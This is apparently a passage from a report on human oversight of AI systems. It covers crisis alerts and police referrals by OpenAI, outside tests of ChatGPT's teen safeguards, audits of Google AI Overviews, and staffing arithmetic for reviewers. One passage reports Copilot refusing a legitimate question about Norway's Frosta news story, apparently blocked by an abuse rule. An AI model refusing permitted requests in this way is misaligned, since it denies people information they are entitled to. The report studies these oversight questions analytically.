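### What an alert should disclose

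An alert has to contain enough for the recipient to act and as little else as possible. A parent who reads a full transcript might learn that their child is gay, has been skipping school or hates a stepfather, none of which the parent needs to know to keep the child safe that night. OpenAI's notices to trusted contacts contain only the general reason, a request to check in and a link to advice about difficult conversations.

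Its notices to parents may be too brief. Common Sense Media received one stating that a recent prompt "may be related to suicide or self-harm", but it did not give the time of the conversation. A parent reading it cannot tell whether the child wrote the message ten minutes ago or two days ago. Adding the time would reveal almost nothing private, and the testers recommended including it and some further detail.

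The right amount of detail depends on the recipient.

| Recipient | What the alert should contain |
|---|---|
| Parent | Type of danger, time of the conversation, how urgent it seems, what to do now, a number to call for help |
| Adult whom the user chose | The same, with less about the cause |
| Therapist or school counsellor | The relevant passages, if the user has agreed to share them |
| Emergency services | Name, location if known, nature and timing of the danger, anything that could endanger the responders |
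| Police investigating a threat | The user's identity and the complete relevant exchange, including the chatbot's replies |

Police need to see more of the conversation than a parent does because a court may later have to decide what the user meant. A message that looks like a plan may be part of a role play that the chatbot proposed.

Privacy also matters inside the company. OpenAI gives its reviewers limited access to user information through secure systems and requires them to keep it confidential. A service should also log who opened which conversation, because an employee who reads conversations out of curiosity can harm users even if no alert is sent.

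### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 people were injured.

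O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks later. Human reviewers had considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They found a violation, but not the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required.

The software found the account and people read it, so the failure lay in the threshold for alerting the police. The requirement that violence be imminent was a particular problem because in June the attack was still eight months away. Even a reviewer who foresaw it perfectly might have concluded that it was not imminent. If a company can only ban the user or make an urgent call to the police, it has no suitable response to someone who is dangerous but not about to act. It could send such a case to a police threat assessment unit as a non-urgent report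 and set a date to review it again.

The banned user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Its system for recognising returning users had failed to detect her, so nobody at the company read what she wrote in the months before the attack.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company can treat the danger as credible and imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. She also wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least part of the change came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have had time to apply the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned, but she doesn't mention any such review in her letter. An organisation that lowers its threshold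 should review its most serious closed cases.

Another explanation for what went wrong would require a different remedy. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports allegations that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Canadian police, but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was false that the head of that team was involved and denied that public relations played any part. Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told a British public inquiry that experts in the legal team make these judgements, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

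If the criteria were too strict, OpenAI has addressed the problem by rewriting them. But if senior staff overruled the people who had read the conversations, the company would also need a rule about who has the final say. It could let investigators refer a case on their own authority and require anyone who wants to stop them to give written reasons before the deadline for acting.

The courts have not decided which account is right. Families of seven victims sued in April 2026, and 30 people who had been present at the shooting sued in September. British Columbia also sued (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026), and by November there were 41 suits (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police, but the company has asked the court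 to dismiss the cases. It argues that it had no duty to warn anyone because neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. It also argues that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's conversations as speech.

If the court accepts the first argument, a company that reads a threat will have a weaker duty to act on it than a therapist who hears one. If the court rejects it, companies may refer many more doubtful cases, or review fewer conversations to avoid learning about threats.

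OpenAI also pointed out that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That affects how a reasonable reviewer would have judged the account at the time, and people who know how a case ended tend to see the warning signs as clearer than they were. To judge the decision, outsiders would need to know how many other accounts looked just as alarming in June 2025. The failure to refer this one is very hard to defend if there were ten, but if there were 10,000, referring them all would have sent officers to thousands of homes where nobody was planning anything.

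The public will soon be able to read most of the conversations. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep them sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. Any reviewer's decision could one day face the same scrutiny, so reviewers have good reason to record what they knew and why they decided as they did at the time of the decision.

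### From a few dozen referrals to hundreds

In summer 2025, OpenAI staff met to discuss roughly ten difficult cases and settle when the company should go to the police. Mint reported that OpenAI typically made about 15 to 30 referrals a year, and that its investigators wanted many more while its legal team argued for greater privacy.

OpenAI told the police about a teenage student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. It did not report a teenage boy in Texas who had role-played shooting his teachers and classmates for hours at a time and had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as the employees knew, the boy in Texas had not hurt anyone. But what someone later does or doesn't do can't settle whether the decision to report them or not was right, because reviewers have to judge a case by what they can see at the time.

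Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before. ChatGPT had perhaps one and a half times as many users as a year earlier, so user growth explains little of the rise. The looser criteria probably explain much of it, though better detection or more dangerous use may have contributed. The quarter's referrals still amount to about one for every six million weekly users.

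The increase does not show whether the decisions have improved. If most of the additional referrals concerned real plots, OpenAI had been missing hundreds of dangerous people, but if few did, the police are now visiting many harmless people. Rijo notes that OpenAI published no breakdown by country or type of threat and no count of arrests or charges.

The company says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, and it supported this with news reports on two cases. In one, OpenAI alerted the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, and the FBI passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. Police had reason to think he meant to kill his eight-year-old son by 20 June 2026, and they arrested him on 19 June, three days after the justice ministry's cybercrime unit contacted them. The officer in charge said everything the platform reported proved true when police reached the house, according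 to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026).

The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody because the investigation was taking too long. Prosecutors had not charged him. Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son’s Murder using ChatGPT* reports that he denies meaning to harm his son and that his lawyer describes the messages as unserious talk with a chatbot. A court has ordered electronic monitoring and banned him from contacting the boy or his mother.

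The referral may have saved a child, or a man may have lost 54 days of freedom over things he would never have done. The police could hardly have waited to find out, because there was a named victim and the date was the next day. OpenAI gave investigators the man's identity and messages but not ChatGPT's replies, which would have made the question easier to answer. Without the replies, investigators could not check whether the chatbot had encouraged him or steered the conversation.

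A case in Florida provides firmer support for referrals. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and he recorded details about her movements. OpenAI reported him, police arrested him, and a court sentenced him to eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

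### Testing ChatGPT's alerts from outside

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts in total, before and after OpenAI launched its teen version on 18 August 2026. Part of the test was designed to find out how long a teenager has to talk about a crisis before a parent hears of it.

The testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each one to a parent's account. They divided the accounts among four characters aged 13 to 17. One was suicidal, one harmed herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and contained explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges, but none produced an alert.

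The broader mental health tests ran for weeks and produced four alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from a linked account, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged in advance to call for crisis resources. OpenAI sent two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of them serious, and OpenAI sent two alerts, each within an hour. It did not repeat either of these as the conversations about self-harm and eating disorders continued.

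The institute attributes the missing alerts to the new accounts' lack of history, while OpenAI attributes them to its three-hour delay after accounts are linked. The institute did not publish how many of those accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

That number greatly affects what the lack of alerts shows about their reliability. If 13 accounts had been linked for long enough, alerts that worked in 20% of such conversations would still have produced none about one time in 20, so even on a generous reading the alerts would be unreliable. If only three accounts qualified, alerts that worked about 63% of the time would have had the same chance of producing none. Half the characters also had eating disorders, and OpenAI did not switch on alerts for those until 10 September, so conversations about eating disorders before then could not have triggered one.

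The institute's explanation may be right, but its test cannot separate an account's history from other differences. The accounts that produced alerts were also older, and at least one was paid, while all the new ones were free. To isolate the cause, testers could link a new account, wait a day and then hold one explicit conversation. They could do the same with a linked account that a tester had used only for homework for months. If neither produced an alert and an account with many earlier disclosures did, its history would be the likely reason.

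Even a better test would leave outsiders guessing where the process broke down. An alert can fail to arrive for at least five reasons:

- the link between the accounts was not yet active;
- the software did not flag the conversation;
- the flag waited too long in the queue;
- a reviewer read the conversation and dismissed it, perhaps because it looked like a test;
- OpenAI sent the alert, but the parent did not receive it.

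The tester sees an empty inbox whether a flag was missed, handled late or wrongly dismissed. A missed flag calls for a better detector, a late one for more staff and a wrong dismissal for better training. OpenAI saw a draft of the assessment and could have looked up the test accounts in its records. It could settle the dispute by publishing the time and outcome of each step for those accounts, without exposing any real users.

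An outside test can still show what families experience, including how late an alert arrives and how little it contains. When the same organisation tested AI mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Those services are much smaller than ChatGPT, but they show that a faster response is possible.

The test also found problems that parental alerts cannot solve. On 201 prompts that called for a crisis response, the share of replies naming a crisis line fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, while the share encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not be the cause. When testers registered as 19-year-olds but wrote that they were 13, the system did not move them into the teen version during a week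 of conversation. The teen version's parental alerts would not protect a child who registered as an adult in the same way.

The Los Angeles Times reports that industry partly funds the institute's work and that the OpenAI Foundation is among the funders. This gives the institute a reason to rate OpenAI leniently, which makes the harsh rating somewhat more credible. But Common Sense Media campaigns for regulation and sponsored Adam's Law, so it has a reason to show that voluntary safeguards fail. The figures on how long each account had been linked are still missing, and knowing these interests doesn't make up for that.

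### What OpenAI's safety report would need to contain

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. According to Rijo, it will describe how the company detects and responds to violence and other dangers, and will include anonymised examples and whatever data OpenAI considers relevant. The company has not committed to publishing particular measures.

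OpenAI already publishes the right kind of figures about government requests, which readers can follow from arrival to outcome. In the second half of 2025, it received 224 requests for user data other than the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 146, covering 307 accounts. Its *Trust & transparency* page also lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. For flagged conversations, the format used for government requests would start with the number of flags and then give the number that people read, dismissed, escalated and referred, with separate figures for suicide and violence and for adults and minors.

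Those counts would describe the workload. To judge the decisions, readers would need several other things:

- how long review took, including the slowest tenth of cases and those at night, since an average can hide a flag that waited until morning;
- what recipients found, meaning how many parents confirmed a danger and how many police referrals led to an arrest, a charge, help for the user or nothing;
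- what reviewers missed, estimated from planted cases and from random samples of dismissed and unflagged conversations;
- how many users appealed against a ban and won;
- every known case in which a user whom OpenAI had flagged but not referred went on to hurt someone.

Referral counts by country would also help, with small numbers grouped so that nobody can identify a user. The harm of a needless referral depends partly on where the user lives, because police may respond with a welfare visit in one country and weeks of detention in another, as in Brazil.

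Someone outside OpenAI should check its figures, because the company chooses the examples and decides what counts as a success. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over information about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). An auditor could read a random sample of closed cases under a duty of confidentiality and publish how often they would have decided differently.

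## Overseeing search assistants

A search engine cannot hold each answer until a person has reviewed it. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) explains that Google searches hundreds of billions of pages in less than half a second. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to Search Engine Land. If only a fifth of those searches produced an AI answer and each answer took one minute to review, Google would need about 5.7 million reviewers at work every day. Google usually can't correct an answer afterwards either, because it has no way to reach the person who read it.

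People can still review the material and rules that answers depend on, prepare some answers in advance, and check others later.

| What people review | Who does it | What it catches | How an error gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of question that get no AI answer | Policy staff advised by experts | Whole subjects where a wrong answer is dangerous | The software does not recognise that a question belongs to the class |
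| Prepared answers | Clinicians or other experts | Mistakes and omissions in answers to common questions | The question is not on the list, or differs from a listed one in an important detail |
| Sources an answer may draw on | Editors, librarians or staff who set ranking rules | Answers based on jokes, advertisements and forum posts | The AI misstates a good page or adds a claim of its own |
| Samples of past answers | Trained raters, or experts for difficult subjects | Faults that recur | The fault is rare, or the rater does not know the subject |
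| Complaints | Support staff and experts | Errors that someone outside has noticed | Nobody notices, or the reviewer cannot reproduce the answer |

### Questions that get no AI answer

Soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, one of them suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google responded in *AI Overviews* that it aimed not to show these summaries for hard news and had tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) reports that by March 2026 they appeared for 5.4% of searches about breaking news and major headlines but for 60.5% of health searches. Google can evidently withhold AI answers from most searches on a subject. Many health searches are harmless, though, so a rule for health has to distinguish a question about hiccups from one about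 chest pain.

Once people decide which class of questions to exclude, software has to recognise the questions that belong to it. In April 2025, Hu, Baumann and colleagues sent Google 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy for *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025). AI Overviews appeared for 84% of them. The code of the results pages contained another 157 AI Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. These hidden answers often included anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material, and about 16% of them had little to do with the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones.

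This filter seems to have removed some of the worst answers, but many doubtful ones remained. On 322 pages, an AI Overview appeared with a featured snippet, a passage Google copies from one website. The two were inconsistent in about a third of these cases, most often because their numbers differed. In many of these inconsistent cases, at least one was presumably wrong or incomplete.

A search engine could also withhold AI answers from certain users. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Google's AI features on child accounts and noted that no setting lets minors use Google Search without these features. A parent or school that wants to avoid AI answers has to block the whole search engine.

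### Choosing 500 health questions for clinicians to check

Clinicians can approve answers to common questions in advance. The search engine then has to show the stored text, because an AI that writes a new answer each time may add an error the clinicians never saw.

Suppose a search assistant receives one million health searches a month, spread over 100,000 distinct questions, and its clinicians have time to check 500 answers. Suppose also that people ask the second most common question half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The share of searches that the *n* most common questions cover is then:

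(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,000)

| Most common questions checked | Share of distinct questions | Share of searches covered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 43% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 52% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 75% |

Checking the 500 most common questions would cover more than half of all searches. But the 200 least common of those add only four percentage points, and the clinicians could probably prevent more harm by checking rarer, more dangerous questions instead. To set priorities, they could multiply each question's monthly searches by the chance that the AI's answer is wrong and by the harm a wrong answer would do.

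For example, 20,000 people might ask how long a cold lasts. If the answer is wrong 2% of the time and a wrong answer does one unit of harm, multiplying these three numbers gives a score of 400. Another 400 people might ask whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. If that answer is wrong 10% of the time and a wrong answer does 100 units of harm, the score is 4,000. Reviewers should check the ibuprofen question first, even though people ask it far less often.

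A sensible division might be 300 checks for the most common questions, 150 for the highest-scoring of the rest, and 50 for a random sample of rare questions. In this example, about 91,700 questions come up fewer than ten times a month, and together they account for about 21% of searches. The random sample covers 0.05% of these questions. Even if all 150 high-scoring questions were also rare, more than 99.7% of rare questions would stay unchecked.

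The random sample protects few people directly, but it lets the organisation estimate how often the unchecked answers are seriously wrong. If five of the 50 sampled answers contained a serious error, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 22%. That would mean seriously wrong answers to roughly 3,000 to 20,000 rare questions. The organisation could respond, for instance, by showing no AI answer to rare questions about medicines.

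Real searches are more varied than this, and no list can include the 15% of Google's queries that are new. Hu and colleagues started with a public collection of Bing searches that leaves out infrequent ones, and selected those that contained "baby", "babies", "pregnant" or "pregnancy". Removing near-duplicates and irrelevant searches left 9,516. Even if a list of 500 searches were devoted entirely to these topics, it would cover only about 5% of them.

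Grouping different wordings of the same question lets the list cover more searches, but as with any template, clinicians then have to approve when the software uses an answer as well as the answer itself. For example, a question about ibuprofen for a fever needs a different answer if the person asking is 30 weeks pregnant.

### Checking the sources

A search engine can instead limit the sources its AI uses. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) states that AI Overviews show only information supported by high-quality web results. It also states that the company sets an even higher bar for subjects where a bad answer can do serious harm, such as health and finance, which it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics.

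In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers in Google's AI Overviews match their sources. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with grading criteria written by physicians. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. An automated checker then compared cited statements in the answers with the pages cited for them. After correcting for the checker's mistakes, they estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of these statements, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements in the answers were factual claims with no citation.

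In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. A reviewer who had approved all of those pages would not have prevented this.

Answers whose citations supported their statements were no more accurate by the physicians' criteria either, and answers with no citations scored about the same as the others. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the AI may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and find citations afterwards. In either case, a list of approved sources offers weak protection unless something also checks the finished answer against those sources.

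Users are unlikely to make that comparison. In a survey across 27 countries and regions, only 4% of people said they often or always click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026).

### How Google's quality raters work

Google pays contractors called search quality raters to judge samples of its results. Sullivan counted more than 10,000 of them worldwide in 2020. Before they start, they study Google's guidelines, which are more than 160 pages long, and take a test on them. Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, an account by a former rater, reports pay of around $15 an hour in the United States and lists a high school education among the entry requirements.

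For a typical task, Google draws a few hundred queries and shows the raters two versions of the results, one from the current search engine and one with a proposed change. The raters judge how well each page meets the searcher's need and look up the reputation of the author and the site. Google uses the combined ratings to help decide whether to launch the change. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, the company ran 719,326 search quality tests and 124,942 side-by-side experiments in 2023, and launched 4,781 changes.

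Raters also assess AI answers. Google says it used the rating programme before it launched AI Overviews, and in September 2025 it added three AI Overviews to the guidelines as examples. Marie Haynes (2025) noted that two of them illustrate answers that fail to meet the user's needs.

Ratings mostly affect which version of the search engine people use next. A bad rating does not directly lower a page's position, and Google describes no procedure for removing an AI answer that receives one. Since July 2022, the guidelines have also described ratings as a source of examples of helpful and unhelpful results, and Marie Haynes concludes that Google probably uses them to train its ranking systems. Ratings can therefore influence future results, but they do not help people who have already read the answer.

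Raters can easily notice when a new version gives vaguer answers or prefers poor websites. They are less likely to notice rare dangers, because a sample of a few hundred queries will often contain none. Most raters also lack the training to notice when a fluent answer about a blood test omits something a doctor would mention. A search engine that answers medical questions therefore needs a separate sample of those answers, drawn mainly from dangerous subjects and graded by clinicians.

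Google's other main test has a similar gap. Google gives a new feature to a small share of users, usually starting with 0.1%, and measures what they click and whether they abandon the search. Someone who reads a wrong answer, believes it and leaves satisfied looks the same in these figures as someone who reads a correct one.

### The Guardian's investigation of health answers

In January 2026 the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading health advice. Its reporters had run a range of health searches and shown the answers to charities, medical experts and patient information groups, according to Search Engine Journal's article *The Guardian*. One answer advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could leave patients too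 unwell for treatment. Another answer wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind said some answers about psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid seeking help.

Google replied that the vast majority of AI Overviews are factual and helpful, and that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots. It said that, as far as it could tell, the answers linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. The investigation collected examples and did not estimate an error rate, so it doesn't show how common such answers are. But Google's reply did not address Jewell's objection, because a link to a good website doesn't correct bad dietary advice above it.

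The reporters also found that searches for the normal range for liver blood tests returned figures that did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A patient with an abnormal result could have concluded that nothing was wrong. Google then removed the AI Overviews for two such queries. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the removal applied to those exact queries, and the *Guardian* found that variations such as "lft reference range" still produced summaries at first. *Google Removes AI Overviews for Select Health Searches After Safety Probe* (Particle.news) reports that these summaries later disappeared too.

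Google says that when it finds poor results, it looks for the broader problem and tries to fix many queries at once. Here the broader problem was that a "normal" laboratory value often depends on the patient, as it does for many tests the reporters did not ask about. Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information* reports that Google told the *Guardian* it works on broad improvements but doesn't comment on individual removals. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Google checked those other tests.

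The *Guardian* found that repeating a search could produce a different answer from different sources, so someone handling a complaint may never see what the user saw. A search engine should give each AI answer a reference number and keep the text, sources, time and model version long enough to investigate complaints. A user could then report the number, and neither side would have to argue over screenshots.

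### How often the answers are wrong

Estimates of the error rate differ widely because they measure different things. In 2024, Google found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, and an answer that leaves out an important warning would probably not count.

The largest test of news answers involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 common news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

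| Problem | Share of answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, and the other three assistants had them in 30% to 37%. Answers about fast-moving or complicated stories had the most problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

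These figures describe models that are now well out of date. Assistants were already improving at the time. Among answers that BBC journalists graded, the share with significant problems had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which most users would not do. They also have an interest in showing that AI misuses their work. The study did not cover AI Overviews, partly because Google often showed none for these questions.

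The time journalists spent checking answers may be the study's most lasting finding for anyone planning human review. The 271 journalists graded about 11 answers each, including some on local questions. Some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer, partly because the assistants' sources were missing or did not contain the claim.

Google did better in a test from early 2026. At the request of the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. According to The Decoder, AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. But Oumi (2026) reports that about half of the answers contained facts that their sources did not support.

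In Agnoli and colleagues' newer and harder audit, from September 2026, AI Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness on the physicians' criteria. Missing content, rather than false statements, caused 89% of the lost accuracy points. The answers did well in emergencies, where 95% referred the user to care with appropriate urgency, but about 20 of the 413 emergency questions still did not get a suitable referral.

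For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific false or dangerous claim that a good answer should avoid. AI Overviews made such a claim in 22% of these cases. Some answers had passed a general check for factual errors, and 28% of those still contained one. A reviewer who asks only whether an answer looks correct will probably miss such errors too. Clinicians who check search answers should therefore first write down what each answer must include and must not claim.

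This audit probably makes AI Overviews look somewhat worse than they are in everyday use. The questions averaged 44 words, far longer than most searches, and the physicians had written their criteria for chatbots, which tend to give fuller answers. A language model did the grading, although it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. The main conclusions held when the researchers looked only at shorter questions.

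### Publishers, where an editor approves every article

Unlike a search engine, a newspaper or website that publishes AI-written articles can have an editor read each article before it appears, and every reader then sees the same text.

Starting in November 2022, the technology site CNET published 77 explanatory articles written with an AI tool, most of them about personal finance. The articles carried a note saying that an editor had thoroughly edited and fact-checked them. One nevertheless claimed that $10,000 saved at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, instead of $300. After the news site Futurism reported errors in January 2023, CNET checked all 77 articles and corrected 41, its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, told readers that month. Some corrections were for small errors such as incomplete company names, and others were for phrases that were not entirely original.

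The AI behind these articles was primitive by today's standards, but a careful editor with a calculator could have found the mistake about interest. Automation bias may have played a part, since the text was fluent and the subject routine. The note about fact-checking probably made matters worse by giving readers a reason to trust the figures. Under the EU's exemption for reviewed text, a publisher could even leave out the AI label after a review like this one.

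Still, CNET could repair the damage in a way that a search engine usually can't. It had a complete list of the articles, could recheck them all within days, and could put corrections where later readers would see them. A search engine that stores its most common answers could do the same for those answers.

### Whether withholding an answer sends users to worse sources

A reasonable objection to withholding AI answers from search results is that people will look elsewhere, perhaps to a forum, a supplement shop or a chatbot with fewer safeguards. The evidence on this is mixed.

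For health questions on Google, the ordinary results seem slightly more credible than the sources its AI Overviews cite. Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages that each AI Overview cited with the top five ordinary results for the same question. The ordinary results scored higher on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether a page names a qualified author or discloses who funds it, and there was no difference on the other two. The ordinary results also included more pages from academic hospitals and government health services, while AI Overviews cited more commercial health sites. All of the differences were small. For non-medical questions, however, an earlier study they cite found that AI Overviews drew on more credible websites than the first page of results.

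A better page may still leave readers no better informed, because someone in a hurry may read only a headline or misunderstand a long article. Removing the AI Overview may also leave a featured snippet at the top of the page, and in Hu and colleagues' test the snippets were worse in some respects. About 89% were highly relevant, compared with 97% of AI Overviews, and they came from commercial sites more often. 7% of snippets advised consulting a health professional, compared with 11% of AI Overviews.

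Refusals can also keep people from information they have a right to. Norwegian journalists asked Copilot about one of the country's biggest news stories, the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients. Copilot replied that the topic was off limits. The EBU report suggests that a safety rule about abuse blocked the answer.

Most AI Overviews in Agnoli and colleagues' test told people to get help, so a search engine that withholds an AI answer about an emergency should show a fixed, expert-approved message with the number to call, rather than leave a blank space. For questions about drug interactions or laboratory results, where good medical pages are usually available, it can withhold the AI answer and put those pages first. Withholding the AI answer helps less on subjects with few reliable pages, because the ordinary results may be just as bad.

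A search company could test much of this by showing an AI answer to half of a group of volunteers and ordinary results to the other half, asking both what they would do next, and having clinicians grade the replies. If the people who saw ordinary results made safer decisions on a class of questions, the company would have good reason to withhold AI answers to those questions.

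## What human review costs and how far it scales

A company can estimate how many reviewers it needs from the number of cases, the time each case takes and the hours a reviewer really spends on them:

reviewers = (cases per week × minutes per case) ÷ (60 × productive hours per week)

A reviewer on a 40-hour weekly contract might spend 30 hours reviewing, because breaks, meetings, training, holidays and sick leave take up the rest. The wage bill is the number of reviewers multiplied by each reviewer's paid hours and hourly pay.

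### A service with a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users who each send 20 messages a week, and its detector flags 11,335 users in every million, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that a reviewer takes one minute to read a message and five minutes to decide on a flagged conversation. A real service should replace these illustrative figures with its own.

| What people read | Cases per week | Minutes per case | Reviewers needed |
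|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 20 billion | 1 | 11.1 million |
| Every flag | 11.3 million | 5 | 31,500 |
| Every flag, if none were false | 1.35 million | 5 | 3,750 |
| A random sample of unflagged users | 66,000 | 5 | 183 |

Having people read every message is not feasible. It would take nearly 280 times as many people as Meta's whole safety and security team, which the company's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) puts at around 40,000.

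Almost any company can afford to review a random sample. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of users, so a service with a billion users needs about the same number of reviewers as one with a million.

Flags fall in between, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Reviewers needed for flags |
|---|---|
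| None | 31,500 |
| Two minutes per flag | 12,600 |
| Ten minutes per flag | 63,000 |
| 20 productive hours a week | 47,200 |
| High threshold (sensitivity 70%, specificity 99.9%) | 5,700 |
| Low threshold (sensitivity 97%, specificity 95%) | 142,700 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium requires about 25,800 more reviewers and finds 300,000 more people at risk each week, or about 12 per added reviewer. Lowering it again requires another 111,000 reviewers and finds 105,000 more people each week, or fewer than one per added reviewer. At that point the company could almost certainly help more people by spending the money on something else.

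Five minutes per flag is a reasonable guess. Tabletowo's *Za grosze godzinami oglądają porno i tortury. Tak się robi AI*, which retells a 2023 *Time* investigation, describes workers in Kenya who labelled disturbing texts for OpenAI through the contractor Sama. They said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. The firm said the number was half that, or one every four to seven minutes. A long conversation with a teenager may well take longer to review than a single passage.

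### Nights, languages and a one-hour target

Keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 5.6 people if each is on duty for 30 hours (168 ÷ 30). A company would need about 134 people to do this in each of the EU's 24 official languages, even if few flags arrived.

Large platforms fall short of this in languages with few speakers. In the first half of 2025, Meta listed three reviewers each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish across Facebook and Instagram combined. TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish in 2024, according to *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024). A reviewer can read a machine translation instead, but it may lose the slang a teenager uses to hint at self-harm.

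Speed also takes extra staff. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, relates the number of open cases to how long each one stays open:

average number of open cases = cases arriving per hour × average hours each case stays open

In the example, about 67,500 flags arrive every hour. If each stays open for an hour on average, 67,500 are open at any moment. Reviewers are reading about 5,600 of them, and the other 61,900 are waiting.

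Reviewers can shorten that wait only if they have time to spare. The next table shows this for one reviewer who averages five minutes per flag, when flags arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others.

| Flags per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from flag to decision | Average number of open cases | Decided within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 | over 99% |
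| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 | 95% |
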